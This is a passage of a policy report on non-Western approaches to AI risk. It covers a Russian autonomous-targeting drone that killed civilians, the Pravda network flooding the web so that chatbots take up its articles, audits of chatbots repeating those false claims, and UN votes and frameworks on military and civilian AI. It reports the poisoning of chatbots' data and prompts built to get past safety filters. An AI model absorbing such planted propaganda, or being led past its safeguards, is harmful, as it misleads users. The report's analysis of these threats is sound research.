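An attack on 6 July 2026 provided stronger evidence. Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and its onboard software chose the final aim point, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The drone failed to get past a building on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

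The drone's computer was not encrypted, and investigators found images of the terrain on it, along with code listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that, according to Ukrainian air defence officials, about six drones had flown together without emitting any radio signals. Nvidia confirmed that the recovered computers were its Jetson Orin modules, which sell for a few hundred dollars. It could not confirm what the software had done, so that part of the account comes only from Ukrainian investigators and the experts who worked with them.

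Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so she probably meant either that this case is better documented or that the earlier casualties were injuries rather than deaths.

People chose the petrol station, and the Molniya's software then picked out a propane tank there. Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. A Russian officer could truthfully say that a human ordered the attack, but no human could call it off when the drone was about to hit a block of flats. A flying error killed three people, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have prevented it. The designers gave up control on purpose, to defeat jamming, so this was not loss of control in the usual sense.

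Ukraine has also used autonomous weapons. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

Russian military doctrine still assigns decisions to commanders and treats AI as their assistant, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. That may well be true in headquarters, since the armed forces consider their text-analysis software experimental. They consider image recognition, which is used in drones, much more mature.

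The army also depends on foreign technology. Putin insisted in November 2025 that defence must rely only on Russian AI, yet CSIS found military developers adapting Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on closed networks. Of 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems, more than half came from US companies and under 9 percent from Chinese ones. However, Ukrainian authorities say about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

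### Articles written for chatbots

Russian propagandists have long used fake organisations, and in October 2026 OpenAI exposed a fake Russian think tank that had real employees. The Pravda network takes a cheaper approach, publishing enormous numbers of pro-Kremlin articles on websites run from Moscow. The Daily Declaration (2025) cites an American Sunlight Project estimate of more than 10,000 articles a day. Few people need to read them because, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence the answers of chatbots, which may absorb the articles in training or find them when they search the web.

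Researchers disagree about whether this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, raised the alarm with an audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study in a Harvard Kennedy School journal, found a much smaller effect.

| Test | Sample | Result |
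|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, earlier audit of another Russian network | 10 chatbots, 19 false stories, 570 answers | 32% repeated the story, some with a warning |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 false claims | 33% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | 10 chatbots | 24% repeated the claim or gave no answer |
| Harvard journal study, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |

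Part of the difference comes from what each test counted. In NewsGuard's earlier audit, 152 answers stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Without those 29, the rate falls from 32 to 27 percent. The May figure, from NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), includes chatbots that gave no answer, so it doesn't show a fall from March. The Harvard journal study also criticises the March audit for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing all of them.

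The study also has weaknesses. It tested only four chatbots with 13 prompts, in English, on a single day. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers. The most useful finding is that almost all of the 34 answers citing Pravda sites came from narrow questions on subjects that hardly anyone but Pravda had written about, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Only four of the 34 used the site to support the false claim.

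The study concludes from this that chatbots cite Pravda because of "data voids", subjects that lack good sources, and that deliberate manipulation of the models has little to do with it. The two explanations overlap more than this suggests, because a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many voids, and it can invent a story that no serious newspaper has yet had reason to deny. The study does show that users run into the problem only when they ask unusual questions.

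More recent evidence is also fairly reassuring. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* judged that AI search summaries had done "surprisingly well". After NPR showed Microsoft the queries that had failed, those queries stopped producing summaries, but similar ones might still fail. None of these tests measured whether anyone came to believe a false claim.

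### From an ethics code to an AI law

Russian companies addressed recursive self-improvement, one of the main Western warnings about AI, as early as October 2021, when Sber, Yandex and others signed a voluntary AI Ethics Code. Several hundred organisations have joined since. Under the code, people are always responsible for what an AI system does. Its clause on recursive self-improvement asks signatories to cooperate in identifying threats from "strong" AI, meaning systems with general abilities, and puts the use of such AI under state control. But the code sets no thresholds or tests, and it covers only civilian AI.

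Several companies added a declaration on responsible generative AI in March 2024. That December, Russia launched the AI Alliance Network, a group of national AI associations from the BRICS countries and elsewhere. The network gives Russian developers foreign partners while sanctions cut them off from Western ones. As a group of industry associations, it can share research and write principles but cannot inspect laboratories.

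In February 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko announced that Russia would have no AI law for at least two years, but one was in force nineteen months later. In between, Putin set up a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service.

A government draft of March 2026 included familiar elements such as risk categories, liability and users' rights. It also required developers to build and train certain AI systems inside Russia, gave the security services a role in certifying them, and made "traditional values" a principle of regulation. It exempted defence and security uses. Bondar reads the draft as treating AI partly as a tool of political control.

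### What Putin wants to limit

Putin gave his fullest recent account of AI's risks on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference in Moscow. According to Vedomosti, he said that AI had reached a new level of autonomy and that Russia must define which actions agents may not take without a human. Expert's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* reports that he also wanted insurance against such systems' errors. He linked growing autonomy to crime and cyberattacks and, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey*, called AI a potentially more powerful weapon in human hands.

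These remarks overlap with Western warnings about misuse, and the limits on agents resemble the warning about loss of control. But the dangers Putin described in most detail come from abroad. He did not want anyone to be able to press a "button" and make everything in Russia stop working, as he said had happened before. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. His remedy is for Russia to set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models, according to the state outlet Sputnik (*Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread*, 2026). Iran's leaders have a similar fear of depending on foreign AI.

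He did not support a slowdown. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he opposed "excessive bans" and said blocking the technology would be impossible. His doubts about the race for the most advanced models were financial. He said the models cost more and more, and banks that lend for them may not get their money back.

So far Russia is mainly asserting its technological sovereignty. Only the list of actions reserved for humans, which Putin has asked for but nobody has published, could become an answer to the Western warnings. To be one, it would have to bind Sber, which was advertising an agent that works for hours unsupervised on the day of Putin's speech. It would also have to cover drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, but the March draft left out the armed forces. Russia has also voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

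## Votes and signatures: which states accept international rules on AI

Russia is one of very few countries that vote against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the United States joined it in 2025. China mostly abstains. On civilian AI, however, Russia and China want a role for the UN, and the United States objects.

### Seven states, three resolutions

The UN General Assembly cannot make binding law, but its votes put governments on record. On 1 December 2025 it adopted three resolutions on military AI:

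- The one on autonomous weapons asked the parties to a Geneva weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement.
- The one on military AI in general arranged informal talks in Geneva.
- The one on nuclear weapons demanded that humans keep control over command and communication systems, including those that use AI.

The votes in the table come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which lists the states that opposed each resolution and, for the first two, those that abstained. "For or absent" means that a state appears in neither list. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the 2023 summit, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

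| State | Bletchley Declaration | Autonomous weapons | Military AI in general | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Signed | Abstained | For or absent | Abstained |
| Russia | Did not sign | Against | Against | Against |
| Iran | Did not sign | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| North Korea | Did not sign | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Signed | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained |
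| United Arab Emirates | Signed | For or absent | For or absent | Not against |
| United States | Signed | Against | Against | Against |
| All states (for, against, abstaining) | | 164, 6, 7 | 167, 5, 5 | 118, 9, 44 |

The resolution on military AI called for very little. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), it led to a three-day meeting in June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices. The Assembly arranged the meeting in 2025. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea had opposed a similar text in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States therefore changed its position between the two years, after Trump had returned to office.

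India voted against a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN First Committee in 2023, and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. By December 2025, neither country was voting against such resolutions or abstaining.

In October 2026 states voted again on autonomous weapons, this time on a text calling for negotiations. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The United States, Russia and North Korea voted against it, and China and Iran abstained. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* dates the vote to 29 October and attributes it to the General Assembly, but it was more likely held in the Assembly's disarmament committee, whose texts usually reach the full Assembly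 in December. If so, it should be compared with the committee's 2025 vote, which Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, gives as 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. By that comparison, support grew slightly and the main military powers kept their positions.

### Who decides on nuclear weapons

The nuclear resolution had the most abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear weapons states opposed it or abstained. China and India were not among the nine states that opposed it, so if that is right, they abstained.

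That seems odd for China, since Xi had agreed with Biden in Lima a year earlier that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Similarly, the Indian MP Manish Tewari told the UN in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) finds the same view in the resolution and in another Indian statement from 2026.

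The wording may explain the abstentions. The resolution demands human control over whole command, control and communications systems, whereas the Lima promise and Tewari's statement cover only the decision to fire. An army that uses AI to warn of incoming missiles would keep the Lima promise, but to comply with the resolution it might also have to show that people supervise the warning software. A nuclear power can sincerely want a human to decide whether to fire and still refuse to let the UN comment on the rest of its system.

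### China's five conditions

China says it favours a binding agreement on autonomous weapons "when conditions are ripe". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this position deliberately ambiguous, The Times of Israel reports.

The ambiguity is greatest in China's definition. In a working paper for the Geneva talks in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and proposed to ban the unacceptable kind. It listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The Russian Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a useful test of them:

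| Characteristic | The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, operators sent it towards a petrol station, although its software chose the aim point there |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Apparently yes, since it had no radio link |
| It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, it had a list of objects to attack |
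| It learns by itself and develops abilities beyond what humans expected | No evidence of this |

The drone has only two of the five characteristics, so China's ban would not cover it. Critics have a strong case that the ban would cover almost nothing, because a weapon must have all five to be banned. No general would want a missile that attacks anything it meets, cannot be recalled and develops in ways its makers did not foresee, so an army gives up nothing by promising not to build one. The last characteristic is closest to Western fears about loss of control, yet under this definition a weapon that rewrote its own goals would still be acceptable if someone could switch it off.

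China's proposed prohibition does not apply to the weapons it calls "acceptable." China describes these as weapons that remain under human control, that a person can suspend at any time, and that comply with the laws of war. Its defenders can argue that these conditions would also act as rules. If China accepted them as a binding duty, they would rule out the Molniya, but so far it has offered them only as a description.

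### Russia's case for existing law

Russia argues in its submissions to the Geneva talks that no new treaty is necessary because the laws of war already apply in full to autonomous weapons. Those laws require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. In Russia's view, people can control a weapon without supervising it during the attack if they limit where, for how long and against what it operates. Russia also argues that a machine may make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier, and worries that broad new limits would hinder civilian technology.

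This is partly correct, since a Russian officer who sends a drone to kill shoppers commits a crime whether or not the drone uses AI. But existing law gives little guidance on how much a person must know about the target, or whether an attack must remain reversible until the end. It also depends on finding someone responsible. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose the petrol station and the software chose a propane tank there, but the drone exploded at a building on the way that nobody had targeted. Investigators could read the drone's list of targets only because its computer was unencrypted. New rules could require that operators be able to abort an attack, or that there be a record of what the software did. Russia would then have to give up a design it adopted to defeat Ukrainian jamming.

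Russia's conduct in Geneva suggests that it wanted to avoid the argument. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum there, has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

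Russia blocked the agenda when the parties met again on 16 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. It demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Excélsior had reported before the meeting that Russia was using procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine.

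At UN talks on AI weapons, the United States preferred non-binding guidelines, which it proposed to draft over five years. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating rules at once. On 21 November the parties agreed on "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028 but did not say whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted it fell short of what the Secretary-General wanted.

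Over 100 states had favoured a treaty. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons. Ukraine uses such weapons in a war for its survival, so its position shows that a country can need them and still be willing to discuss limits on them.

### Fewer signatures on military AI, more in New Delhi

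A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produces voluntary principles. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023, but China declined to endorse the next text, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Those that signed said they intended to follow non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, a clear chain of command and proper testing.

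The general AI summits, by contrast, gained signatures as they moved away from catastrophic risk. China and India signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States refused. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration is voluntary and deals mainly with access to computing power, skills, economic growth and social benefits.

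India wanted this emphasis. At the summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented principles for AI that included ethics, accountability, national sovereignty and access for everyone. A few months earlier, his government had published guidelines that favoured innovation and existing laws over a new AI law. The developers' commitments announced in New Delhi also reflect India's priorities. Companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages and cultural settings. Such testing has some value for safety, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hindi. However, the companies did not promise to test for that failure, and the commitments set no thresholds.

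India has a reasonable argument for its priorities, since most Indians are more likely to suffer from a bad medical chatbot, or from having no access to AI at all, than from a runaway frontier model. But a large cyberattack could harm India even if it had trained none of the models involved. India's government has been more specific about nuclear weapons, where it has its own arsenal to protect, than about AI systems that escape human control.

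### Forums that compete with Washington

China, Russia and many developing countries want international bodies in which American companies and the US government have less influence. The most widely supported of these is the UN's scientific panel on AI. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Russia, China and most of America's allies voted in favour, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ukraine abstained because one member, Andrei Neznamov, is Russian.

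The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The U.N.'s AI panel will publish an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Its members can warn about loss of control if the research supports it, but they have no power to inspect a laboratory or delay a model. Governments are to discuss the panel's findings in a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the United States also objected. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI.

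Premier Li Qiang announced China's own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organisation, in Shanghai in July 2025. Its headquarters would probably be in the same city. He presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and stop a few countries and companies from effectively owning AI. The action plan China published at the time also covers risk assessment and safety, so the organisation could take up catastrophic risk, though in a forum whose agenda and location China chose.

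The BRICS countries, which include China, Russia, India, Iran and the Emirates, issued a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro the same month. They put the UN at the centre and stressed national sovereignty, development and fair access to technology. Those five governments could agree on this because each wants more AI and less dependence on American suppliers, whereas a common limit on dangerous models would mostly restrict China.

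Russia proposed its own resolution in November 2026. A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN. The Russian outlet CNews reports 42 abstentions and names North Korea and Belarus among the co-sponsors. According to CNews, the text calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states, and explicitly excludes military uses. The United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

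Russia and North Korea want the UN to discuss who gets access to AI, but vote against UN resolutions on what armies may do with it. The United States opposes UN involvement in both areas. China's position is harder to classify. According to CNews, its representative called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety at the Security Council in September, and also accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

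Wider access to AI resources can improve safety, because poor countries need expertise and computing power to test the models they import. They also have little reason to support limits that would keep them behind. But access now takes up most of the agenda. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Assembly's president mentioned risks in his summary but asked above all for governance that includes developing countries and prevents a new divide. None of these forums has proposed a threshold at which a developer must stop.

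### G42 and American chips

The Emirati company G42 has gone further than any Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments. It signed in Seoul in May 2024 and published its safety framework in February 2025, around the deadline. G42 builds AI models and data centres in Abu Dhabi, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser.

G42's framework sets capability thresholds for two dangers, biological threats and offensive hacking. It defines four levels of protection for releasing a model and four for guarding its weights against theft, with stricter measures for more dangerous models. G42 presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be below that threshold.

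The shortcut saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive tests, and it will usually give the right answer. It could fail for a model that is mediocre in general but has had special training in biology or hacking, if the chosen benchmarks don't measure those skills well. With the shortcut, G42 may also rarely need to run a full dangerous-capability evaluation. The company is not known to have published results comparing any of its models with the thresholds, so there is little evidence of how its framework works in practice.

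G42 had a strong reason to look trustworthy to Washington. Five weeks before G42 signed in Seoul, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company, under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. G42 had already promised to phase out the Chinese equipment that worried American officials. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

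The timing makes it plausible that access to American chips influenced G42's decision to sign, but it explains the company's safety framework less well. American officials worried mainly that chips or models would reach China, and a policy on biological threats does little to prevent that. The Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute also signed in Seoul and relies on American chips, but it was missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025, so a company in G42's position could have done less. G42 also wants to sell computing power to foreign governments and businesses, which gives it a commercial reason to have a safety policy to show them.

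The United Arab Emirates depends on American chips, but it did not vote with the United States on military AI in December 2025. The United States opposed all three resolutions, and the Emirates opposed none of them.
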